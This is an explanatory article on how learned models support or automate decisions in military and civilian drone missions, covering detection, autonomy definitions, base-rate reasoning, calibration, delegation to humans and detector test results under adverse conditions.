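# Machine-learning decision support and autonomy in military and civilian drone missions

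## What learned models do in a drone mission, and what makes a mission ambiguous

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board, flown by a remote pilot, onboard software or both. Armies use drones to watch, correct artillery fire and attack. Rescue teams search hillsides with them, surveyors inspect buildings and biologists follow herds. A drone's camera produces more footage than anyone can watch carefully, so many of these users run it through a learned model, which is software that developers fit to example data instead of writing explicit rules for its behaviour. The model marks what may be a tank, a missing walker or a damp wall. Some models also rank these finds or recommend a next step, and in a few weapons the software takes that step without waiting for a person.

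Such a model is easiest to justify when the footage can answer the question and the crew only needs the answer faster. For many of the decisions drone crews make, the footage isn't enough. It may not show whether a man is a fighter, whether a shape in the heather is a person, or who launched the aircraft circling an airport. How a learned model affects these decisions depends a good deal on where in the mission it is used.

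### From the camera to the action

In a hypothetical but ordinary mission, a small reconnaissance drone circles over farmland a few kilometres from a front line, and a man walks across one of the fields carrying something long and thin.

The chain begins with sensing. People choose the drone's height, route and camera, which determine how many pixels the man will fill. Software cannot fully make up for too few pixels later. The Ukrainian military takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, and covers the period up to the end of 2024.

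A learned model's first job is detection. The software compares patches of each frame with patterns it learned in training and puts a box around whatever resembles a person or a vehicle. Live video runs at 30 frames a second or more, with millions of pixels in each frame, so computing power soon becomes the limit. People label the training images beforehand. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote labelling rules that covered factors such as resolution and season, and kept a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. Several small models, each fitted to one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. The team had trained its earliest models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the footage began to come from drones,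 which showed objects from different angles and at different sizes. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

Tracking links the bounding boxes from one frame to the next, so that a man who goes behind a hedge is counted as the same man when he comes out. CSIS found that the Ukrainian systems still had trouble with fast or camouflaged targets. An operator watching the hedge may be the only check on whether the software has merged two men into one.

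Classification gives the boxed object a label from a fixed list. Ukraine's acoustic sensors do this with sound. A model first separates possible aerial threats from cars, birds and voices, then sorts the threats into helicopters, cruise missiles, petrol-engined drones and turboprop aircraft. When a new type of drone appears, the developers need about a week to gather enough recordings to add it, and until then the list has no correct label for it. The label usually comes with a confidence score, say 0.87. The score is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of every hundred objects labelled at 0.87, about 87 should match the label. For the man in the field, the list might include "person" and "person with weapon". Whether he is a combatant depends on what he belongs to and what he is doing, not on his shape, so people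 have to make that judgement whether or not the screen makes this plain.

Software then combines the sighting with information from other sources, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and reports that civilians send in by chatbot. Models can pick names and places out of intercepted text far faster than analysts can. In Ukraine, commanders see the combined information on a shared digital map on their phones and tablets. At the end of 2024, though, people still did most of the classifying and logging of events in drone video.

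In the same Ukrainian system, a model ranks live video feeds by how much is happening in them, so feeds from nearly empty fields drop down the queue. An operator may never see the man, or may see him only because something exploded nearby. At a later stage, models rank targets. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, a 2025 paper on counter-drone systems (the sensors, software and weapons that detect, classify and stop drones), describes a model trained by trial and reward. The model selects which incoming drone the defenders should stop first, and other equipment determines how to stop it. A human operator approves or changes the ranked list.

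A list like that is already a recommendation, and the software that produces it is a decision support system, which processes data and recommends an action that a person then accepts or rejects. Such systems are decades older than today's learned models. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Users of a learned model have no such formula to check. The researchers also distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision, and they see many cases in which the software appears to have weakened that role.

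Then a person decides what to do, and a person or a machine does it. For a typical strike in Ukraine, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) counts three to six people for one small drone hitting one target: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Instead of a strike, the commander may order a second pass with a better camera or leave the man alone.

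Defenders of these systems emphasize that last human step. Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper and also reports that a US Army corps using the targeting software Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That reduction complicates Cooper's assurance, because the other 1,980 people also made small judgements, such as which blur deserved another look and which report to doubt. Software now makes those judgements, or nobody does, and the commander's final decision depends on them.

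### What people mean by an "AI drone"

The phrase "machine-learning decision support and autonomy" covers at least three arrangements. In decision support, the drone only supplies pictures, and a system on the ground adds boxes and rankings to a screen. In terminal guidance, a person picks a specific target and software steers the drone onto it over the last stretch of the flight, often because jamming has cut the radio link. In autonomous targeting, the drone selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it.

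Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one arrangement often don't hold for another. With decision support, they worry that people will hand over the moral weight of choosing whom to kill while still formally making the choice. With weapons that act alone, they worry mostly about reliability. But their own category of "last mile" autonomy combines different arrangements. It includes drones that finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, and also weapons that make the final selection themselves within limits someone set beforehand, which is autonomous targeting even if it happens only at the end of a mission.

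The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target or a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies this wording to a swarm of drones launched at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the software chose those targets.

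The word "select" is also ambiguous. Heather Roff, a research scientist quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asks whether it means more than "detect". The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, which only partly resolves the ambiguity, because a classifier also identifies things.

The directive also has a larger gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the lethal decision may really be made upstream of the drone, in the software that fuses the feeds and assigns the targets. It proposes counting any such software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. The case for this is strong where people approve whatever target the software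 ranks first, but it would mean that a very wide range of software needs a weapons review.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article on the law of armed conflict, notes that autonomous weapons, usually defined as those that select and engage targets without human input at the time, include quite mundane systems that are decades old. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, found radar transmitters by their signals and destroyed them, but a man in a field emits no comparable signal. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that nobody had truly fielded a drone that can take a general goal and carry out the whole mission alone, and that Russia was the closest to doing so.

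### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

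The match is only approximate. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person chose its target, although that person may be unable to intervene after launch. CSIS, writing on Ukraine, calls it human-in-the-loop practice when operators can override an autonomous function, which is closer to on the loop by the definitions above. A drone can also change category without a change in hardware. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission with only human supervision, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must approve each engagement. That requirement is procedural, so a change in procedure could take the operator out of the loop. Partly for this reason, many critics call for meaningful human control, which goes beyond formal approval by requiring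 that a system respond to human reasons and that a person remain responsible.

Civilian engineers use the same terms but focus on when the software should refer a question to a person. *From Photons to Physics*, a 2025 paper on drones that inspect the insides of buildings, proposes that the system consult a human appraiser whenever its confidence about something, such as what a wall is made of, drops below a threshold. The appraiser's answer becomes training data, so the system should need to consult the appraiser less often. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, also from 2025, finds that few systems use a model's uncertainty to decide when a person should step in. Using uncertainty this way depends on calibration, because a model that is wrong but confident will not trigger a referral.

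### Ambiguity, risk and error

A decision involves risk when the person making it knows the odds, as with a fair die or a battery that fails on one flight in 500. It involves ambiguity when information the decision depends on is missing, or when the available information supports several interpretations. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents could justify both preferences.

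Drone crews usually don't know the odds that what they see is what it appears to be. A man in a field may be holding a rifle or a hoe. A sharper image could show which, but not whether he is a combatant, because farmers near a front line may own rifles and soldiers dig with spades. On a mountainside, a red patch may be a missing hiker's jacket, an abandoned tent or a stain on the rock, and the family may not remember what the hiker was wearing. Sending a team to check means leaving another gully unsearched.

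An airport controller who sees an unidentified light near the runway may be looking at an approaching aircraft, a hobbyist's drone or a foreign state's drone. Hybrid warfare is hostile action that mixes military and other means, often deniable and kept below open war. Sprengel (2021), in *Drones in hybrid warfare*, explains why drones suit it well. A tank's purpose is fairly plain, whereas one drone can scout, attack or frighten, and modified parts can disguise its owner. The owner can also blame the drone's software for what it did, which Sprengel calls technical deniability. More searching will probably clear up the doubt on the mountainside, but near the runway an opponent may be working to maintain it.

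A learned model can output a number for all three scenes, and that number can be mistaken for a measure of risk. A score of 0.87 for "rifle" reflects how well some pixels fit the training images and doesn't indicate whose side the man is on.

People who receive such a score can rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it more than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion). A single bad outcome is not enough to show either error, because both depend on the model's accuracy across many cases. For example, a rescuer who follows a false alert up a gully may still have been right to trust a model with a good record.

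### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Anyone can calculate how often a model's alerts will be right if they know its error rates and how rare the thing it is searching for is. Tests on stored images and recordings measure those error rates and how much they worsen under distribution shift, but the tests don't involve people who might be misled. Experiments in which people receive machine advice can distinguish automation bias from reasonable trust because the experimenter knows the correct answer, although the stakes are usually simulated.

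Reports from wars describe decisions with real consequences, but the facts in them are poorly established. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that, without privileged access, it is difficult to establish what part a decision support system played in any particular use of force. Accident investigators can often reconstruct a single failure in detail, but this doesn't show how common such failures are. Civilian missions have the great advantage that the truth often becomes known, because searchers find the hiker or learn that the patch in the image was a tent. Records of hybrid campaigns, by contrast, can document how officials acted on a sighting that nobody ever explained. Rules for human oversight show what governments and companies require on paper, but trials with real operators are needed to find out whether the supervising person changes what happens.

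## What a model's alert is worth in an ambiguous scene: the probability argument

A drone crew that receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. Developers' tests answer a different question: how often the model raises an alert when a target is present, and how often it raises one when there is none. To get from the test results to an answer, the crew also needs the base rate, which is the share of objects in view that really are targets. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

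P(target | alert) = P(alert | target) × P(target) / P(alert)

The upright bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of a target given an alert. P(alert) is the probability of any alert, true or false.

In an invented example, a drone's camera takes in 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. The model flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects, which makes 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Of the 67 alerts, 27% are right. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same model raises 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, and 95% are right.

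The results differ so much because the odds of a target were different before the alert. This model is 18 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (90% versus 5%), so an alert multiplies the odds of a target by 18, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, and even odds become 18 to 1. If distribution shift doubles the false-alarm rate, the multiplier drops to 9. In the scene with 20 targets, 18 of 116 alerts are then correct, or about 16%.

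In an ambiguous mission, the base rate is usually unknown. Developers can measure a model's error rates on stored images, but no one has counted the fighters among the people in a particular village. An officer who thinks that one person in 50 there is a fighter should put the probability that an alert is correct at 27%. A colleague who accepts the same error rates but thinks that one person in ten is a fighter should put it at 67%, so the two can disagree about whether to strike.

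Some military base rates are far lower than one in 50. During 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could end in friendly fire. Software that mistook only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

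The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of images a model checks. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe an inspection model that is wrong on 5% of image patches. If an item takes 30 patches to cover, the chance of at least one error is 78.5%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Errors on 30 consecutive video frames of one bush wouldn't be, but errors on images of 30 separate fields would be closer to independent.

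### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a crew member checks all 67 alerts in the first scene and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, approving 16.2 of the 18 on average. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 49 false alerts, 9.8 still get through, and about 62% of the approved alerts are right, up from 27% before the check. If the reviewer tends to defer to the model and catches only 40%, 29.4 false alerts get through and the figure is about 36%, though in both cases the log lists every approved alert as approved by a person.

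Experiments can measure how much people defer. But a reviewer who defers to nobody can produce almost the same bad result, simply by finding the same images confusing that the model does. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the rate at which two readers make the same false-positive error into the overlap expected by chance and an extra amount due to correlation. With individual error rates p and q and a correlation r between the errors, the standard formula is:

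joint error rate = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In the example, p is the model's 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose that the reviewer, looking at all the objects without the model, would mistake 20% of the non-targets for targets. If the two sets of errors are independent, the reviewer accepts 20% of the model's false alarms and catches the other 80%, as before. With a correlation of only 0.2, the share of the 980 non-targets that fool both the model and the reviewer rises from 1% to about 2.7%. About 27 false alerts then survive review instead of about ten, and only 38% of approved alerts are right. This happens even though the reviewer is just as accurate as before and no more inclined to defer to the model.

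When a person and a model look at the same poor picture, their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on doctors working with AI, notes that in breast screening the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for the software. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and AI models at spotting synthetic images that could serve as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and each model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of the four models. A second model is therefore likely to be a weaker check than a person of similar skill.

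*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors were less correlated between people and models (0.41) than between two models (0.60), on questions about facts, bias and unsafe behaviour by software. Reviewers who saw a model's candidate answers were right on 20.6% of the questions that the model got wrong, against 36.7% for reviewers who saw none, although the comparison doesn't establish that seeing the answers caused the difference. These correlations make a value of zero implausible, but they cannot simply go into the formula for false alarms on drone footage because they come from other tasks and cover errors of every kind.

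A reviewer can reduce the overlap by using information that the model did not have. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), the lawyer Renato Wolf distinguishes between reviewing the software's own data to see whether the result seems right and applying a feature that the software has not yet used. To check the man in the field, the operator might make a second pass from another angle or call someone who knows whether people are harvesting there. The additional check takes time and, as Wolf points out, will lead the operator to reject some real targets.

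### Thresholds and the price of each error

The 90% and 5% in the example depend partly on where somebody sets the alert threshold. The model gives each object a score, and a score above the threshold becomes an alert. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the share of targets found to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The crew now gets about 17 alerts, of which 12 are right (71%), but the model misses eight targets instead of two.

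Wolf describes a similar trade-off for software that compares people with a profile of an armed group's members. In his example, someone who fits the whole profile has a 99% probability of being a member, but only half the members fit it completely. If commanders accept a 90% fit, the software finds more members but also flags more civilians.

Wolf's article uses "rate of false positives" for the share of flagged people who are not targets. Engineers normally use it for the share of non-targets that the model flags. In the invented example, the engineers' rate is 5%, but 73% of the alerts are false. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully quote 5% to a commander who takes it to mean that 95% of alerts are correct. Wolf's first precaution is to establish the rate of wrong classifications, on which the commander's other decisions then depend. In his sense of the term, that rate must be recalculated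 wherever the base rate changes.

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the object is what the crew is looking for. Acting is the better choice when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. This gives a break-even probability:

threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

In a rescue search, a false alarm sends rescuers up a gully for nothing, while a miss may leave someone to die. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should check anything with a probability above about 1%. Suppose there is one missing hiker among 1,000 shapes on a mountainside, and the model has the same error rates as before. It will raise about 50 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them will be right. By this rule, each alert is still worth checking. But each walk leaves less daylight and fewer available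 rescuers, so false alarms do more harm as they add up. A sensible team would therefore first send the drone lower for another look.

For a strike, a false alarm is worse than a miss. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, the break-even probability is 91%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the break-even probability is 99%. An alert with a 27% chance of being right is therefore more than enough to send rescuers but far from enough to justify a strike. These weights are invented too, and people will disagree about them. A miss can also do serious harm in war, such as when the missed target is a gun about to fire on a town.

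The law of armed conflict allows some of this weighing. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost, such as delay or a lost target. He expects commanders to quantify both kinds of error and balance them. That is a reasonable demand to make of the software's test record, but it is much harder to meet for a village whose base rate is a guess. The formula above is still useful, because using it requires whoever sets the threshold to state the ratio they have assumed.

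### What the score has to mean

A threshold of 91% makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, so that 91% of the objects scored at 0.91 are targets. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measures miscalibration with the usual metric, expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of predictions with similar confidence.

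A crew needs scores that separate targets from everything else, as well as good calibration. In the scene with 20 targets, a model that scored every object at 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the targets.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the developers tune their model on a test set in which half the objects are targets, and correctly assign its alerts a score of 0.95. Over the field where 2% of objects are targets, the same alerts are right only 27% of the time, so the score is badly overconfident even though the images are as sharp as those in the test set. Anyone who knew the new base rate could correct the score with a simple calculation, but the crew can only guess at that rate, and the screen still shows 0.95.

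Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that a learned model returns an output for any input, even one far from every training example. Training does not guarantee that such an input will get a low score. They want operators to understand this well enough to expect errors that look stupid to a person, such as a confident match between a new civilian depot and the supply sites of an earlier war.

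### Letting the machine decide the confident cases

If scores are trustworthy, an attractive way to share the work is for the machine to decide cases in which its confidence is high and refer the rest to people. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which a classifier may decline to answer. The best recent case for it is *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

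The method compares the accuracy of a machine deciding alone with that of people who see the model's probability. If a calibrated model gives probability x that a statement is true, the machine will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is how often people decide correctly after seeing x. Each case should go to the machine or to people, whichever is more accurate at that x.

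To estimate V, the economists had 1,501 people each judge 30 factual statements while seeing an assessment from the language model GPT-4o. When the assessment was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the model alone would have been right half the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the model, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases in those two ranges and leave the rest to people.

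In a second experiment with new participants, selective delegation was right on 74.9% of statements. People who decided every case themselves were right on 72.3% with the model's advice and 68.9% without it. Full automation would have scored about 73.3%, so including human decisions improved accuracy slightly. Selective delegation also cut the average human time per statement by more than half. A drone crew could spend the time saved on the ambiguous cases.

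When the economists hid the model's assessment from people on the referred cases, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hiding it should also help keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the model's, so that they share fewer errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this. On 122 low-confidence questions routed to people, seeing the model's two best answers helped when the model was right but gave no significant benefit on the 76 questions where it was wrong.

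The argument for automation depends on people handling a model's advice badly. As Agarwal and colleagues note, a person who combined all the evidence by Bayes' rule would do at least as well on average as the machine, since they could always adopt its assessment. Better training might therefore narrow the range of cases worth automating, though automation would still save time.

The policy is harder to apply to a drone mission. About 65% of the statements were true, and the main analysis counted every error equally. In the invented field, an alert has a 27% chance of being right, which is below the 0.33 cut-off, so the machine would dismiss all 67 alerts without showing them to anyone. It would classify about 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly but miss every target. If the score were left at the uncorrected 0.95, the machine would approve all 67 alerts, 49 of them false. Accuracy is a poor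 goal when targets are rare, and a wrong base rate can switch a case between automatic dismissal and automatic approval without a person reviewing it.

The rule can also account for some errors being worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares ways of doing this with a single reviewer. With the weights used earlier, software in a rescue search could forward alerts freely but would need near certainty to discard one. Software supporting a strike could discard low scores much more freely but would send almost every proposal to attack to a person. The two missions therefore differ in which confident cases are safe to automate.

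All of this depends on confidence scores staying reliable when conditions change, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, adding synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. They then tried the simplest form of delegation, setting aside the 10% of pictures with the lowest confidence. On clean pictures, this improved accuracy on the rest. The benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because many of the errors had high confidence and so were not set aside.

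Standard methods for correcting the confidence scores helped little. When the researchers rescaled the scores using clean pictures, the calibration error under medium cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the models trained on satellite or aerial imagery. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. The pictures were degraded synthetically and the models sorted whole scenes into categories, so the exact figures won't carry over to a drone looking for people, though the drift towards overconfidence may.

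Shi and colleagues found delegation disappointing even without bad weather. In their data, people were right and the model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and human-model pairing, even the best routing rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone. The economists may have had more success because they calibrated their model on about 42,000 statements of the kind it would then judge. Shi's team set its routing rules on a mixture of tasks and included two tasks that were not used to set the rules.

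A designer can add a test that doesn't rely on the model's confidence, such as measuring how far an image is from the training data. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* includes a similar safeguard, in which the system takes a fixed action when it detects an input outside its range, but this protects only against the shifts the system detects.

Agarwal and colleagues regard calibration as a fairly weak requirement, because a designer can recalibrate a model with a sample of cases with known answers, and can repeat this as conditions slowly change. This is realistic for a rescue service, whose teams usually find out whether the red patch was a jacket. It is much less realistic for strikes, because an opponent can change clothing, vehicles or camouflage within days, and the crew may never learn who the man in the field was.

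## Tests of learned models on drone images and sensor data

The model error rates assumed in the probability argument depend heavily on which images developers use to test the model.

### How developers train and score a detector

An object detector is a learned model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Most developers start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, then train it further on thousands of drone images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. After each batch, an algorithm compares the model's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. Developers keep back some images for a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the alert threshold, and a test set, which they use to score the result. The test set should play no part in training or tuning.

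Testers usually decide whether a model's box is correct by measuring its intersection over union (IoU) with the box a human drew. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a model's box normally counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If a test set contains 100 people and the model draws 90 boxes, 72 of them correct, recall is 72% and precision is 80%.

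Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. To summarize this trade-off, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve, called average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the types of object, and a stricter version also averages over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. Because mAP combines precision and recall across thresholds, a score of 60 out of 100 doesn't mean that the model finds 60% of objects. A crew flies with one threshold, so it learns more from measurements of recall and false alarms at that threshold.

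Human labels can be wrong too. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels on a public collection of 33,771 low-altitude photographs of replica landmines and found missing labels, misplaced boxes and false boxes. Detectors trained on the corrected labels had an average mAP of 87.5 on the test images, but the same detections averaged 43.0 when scored against the original labels.

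### Why views from a drone are difficult

The first difficulty is that people take up very few pixels in drone images. HIT-UAV is a public set of 2,898 thermal images that drones took from 60 to 130 metres up. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) reports that the average person in it covers 0.09% of the image, and that a typical box around a person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. Small detectors often shrink an image before processing it. Shrinking a 4K frame from 3,840 pixels across to 640 would leave a 12-pixel-wide person two pixels wide. The alternative is to cut the frame into tiles and process each at full resolution. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, needed 24 tiles per frame, and so 24 times the computing, on the kind of small drone whose computer runs off the flight battery.

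Small objects also expose a flaw in the scoring rule. If two boxes have the same size and one sits d pixels to the side of the other, then for boxes of width w:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

If a predicted box is two pixels to the side of the labelled box, the overlap score (intersection over union) is 0.88 for boxes 32 pixels wide but 0.33 for boxes 4 pixels wide. The second detection counts as an error because it scores below 0.5, although an operator would see a box on a person. Zhang and Su examined detections that scored below 0.5 and had no other labelled person nearby, and found that 83.8% were correct by a measure based on distance. Low scores on tiny people are therefore partly due to the overlap measure. Venkat and Anjali avoided the problem by counting a hit whenever the model's point landed inside the labelled box or within 1.5 pixels of it.

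The flight and the scene also make people harder to detect. A person seen from overhead is mostly head and shoulders, and the outline changes as the camera tilts. Wind shakes the drone and blurs the picture. Smoke and falling snow reduce contrast, and sun-warmed ground can hide a warm body from a thermal camera. In test flights by Venkat and Anjali, a person walking along a trail was among a standard detector's 16 highest-scoring points in up to 92% of frames from 117 metres. A person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes was among them in at most 7.5% of frames. That low rate matters for searches because many missing hikers are injured and lying still. The footage came from one site over two days, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

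A drone that can fly slowly can still find people under partial cover. Venkat and Anjali describe work by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, who combined thermal images taken along a flight path so that the leaves in front of a person blurred away. Their drone found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. It flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and covered roughly six hectares in eight flights. The method also requires people to keep still and be warmer than the ground.

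### Familiar and unfamiliar ground

A drone takes many nearly identical frames within a few seconds, so if developers divide the frames at random, the test set will contain scenes almost identical to those in the training set. Venkat and Anjali sorted the HIT-UAV images into 39 recording blocks and found that the published training and test sets both contained frames from every block. Their small detector found 32.7% of people with the published division, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images from the held-out blocks. They also had to infer the blocks from the frames' identifiers, so a held-out block may not be a separate flight. In one repackaged release of HERIDAL, a widely used set of mountain-search photographs, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

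The study then tested YOLO11n, a popular small detector, on mountain locations it had not been trained on. Its alert threshold was set at one location to allow 0.5 false alarms per frame and left unchanged. At the new locations, it found 45.1% of the people and produced 0.87 false alarms per frame. An earlier run with the same method produced 1.70 per frame. Across all 1,582 frames, the detector produced about 1,380 false detections and correctly found about 1,390 people, so its precision was around 50%. However, these frames contain almost two people each. A search for one lost hiker over similar ground would produce about as many false detections and hardly any true ones.

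A second check by a larger model on the ground recovered some of the loss. The drone sent this model its 16 best image crops to rescore, and recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points. False alarms fell overall, but the drop could have been due to chance.

Detectors can perform even worse in real searches. Venkat and Anjali describe a study by Manzini and Murphy of a detector with 84% recall and 78.6% precision on the HERIDAL dataset. On 18,759 frames from a search for a missing woman, the detector produced no useful leads. It missed members of the search team and marked bushes and rocks as people.

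Detectors of vehicles and mines also lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes a vehicle detector trained on three sets of infrared drone images. It scored 63.3 mAP (mean average precision) on new images from those sets, 50.8 on a fourth, similar set, and 25.6 on a fifth, which drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Adding real infrared images from the two new settings to the training data raised the scores there to 67.5 and 52.3. Adding ordinary colour photographs from those settings instead, converted to grey, raised them to 59.3 and 33.7. A good part of the problem was therefore unfamiliar scenes and viewing angles rather than unfamiliar heat patterns.

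Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine detector families on the mine photographs from Italy and tested them on photographs from the United States. All 35 lost accuracy, and their ranking changed, so the Italian scores were a poor guide to choosing a detector for the American site. A small YOLO model scored highest in Italy, with an mAP of 0.908 on a scale of 0 to 1. In the United States, most YOLO models fell below about 0.53, while a slower detector called RF-DETR-Large fell only from 0.880 to 0.799.

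### Darkness, smoke and concealment

Few photographs show the same place both in clear conditions and in fire or bad weather, so researchers usually add the bad conditions with software. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, did this for nine conditions, each at three strengths, using HERIDAL and a second dataset, SARD, in which actors play lost or injured people. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a crew would have to in flight. The table gives the range of recall across three quite different detectors with each condition at its greatest strength.

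| Condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The large differences for rain and blur may come from the method. The software scaled the blur to the size of the image. HERIDAL's images are much larger but the people in them are not, so those people were blurred several times as much. That would produce the pattern in the table, but the researchers have not yet run the test that would confirm it. The low-light result is harder to attribute to the method. The darkest setting left about a twenty-second of the original light, which the researchers compare to dim dusk, and changing the threshold would not have helped. They also ran one detector on 300 real night images from drones over cities, where it found 2 of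 759 people. The urban scenes may explain some of the misses, since the detector was trained on images of countryside. Extra training on artificially darkened images raised recall at the darkest setting to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images.

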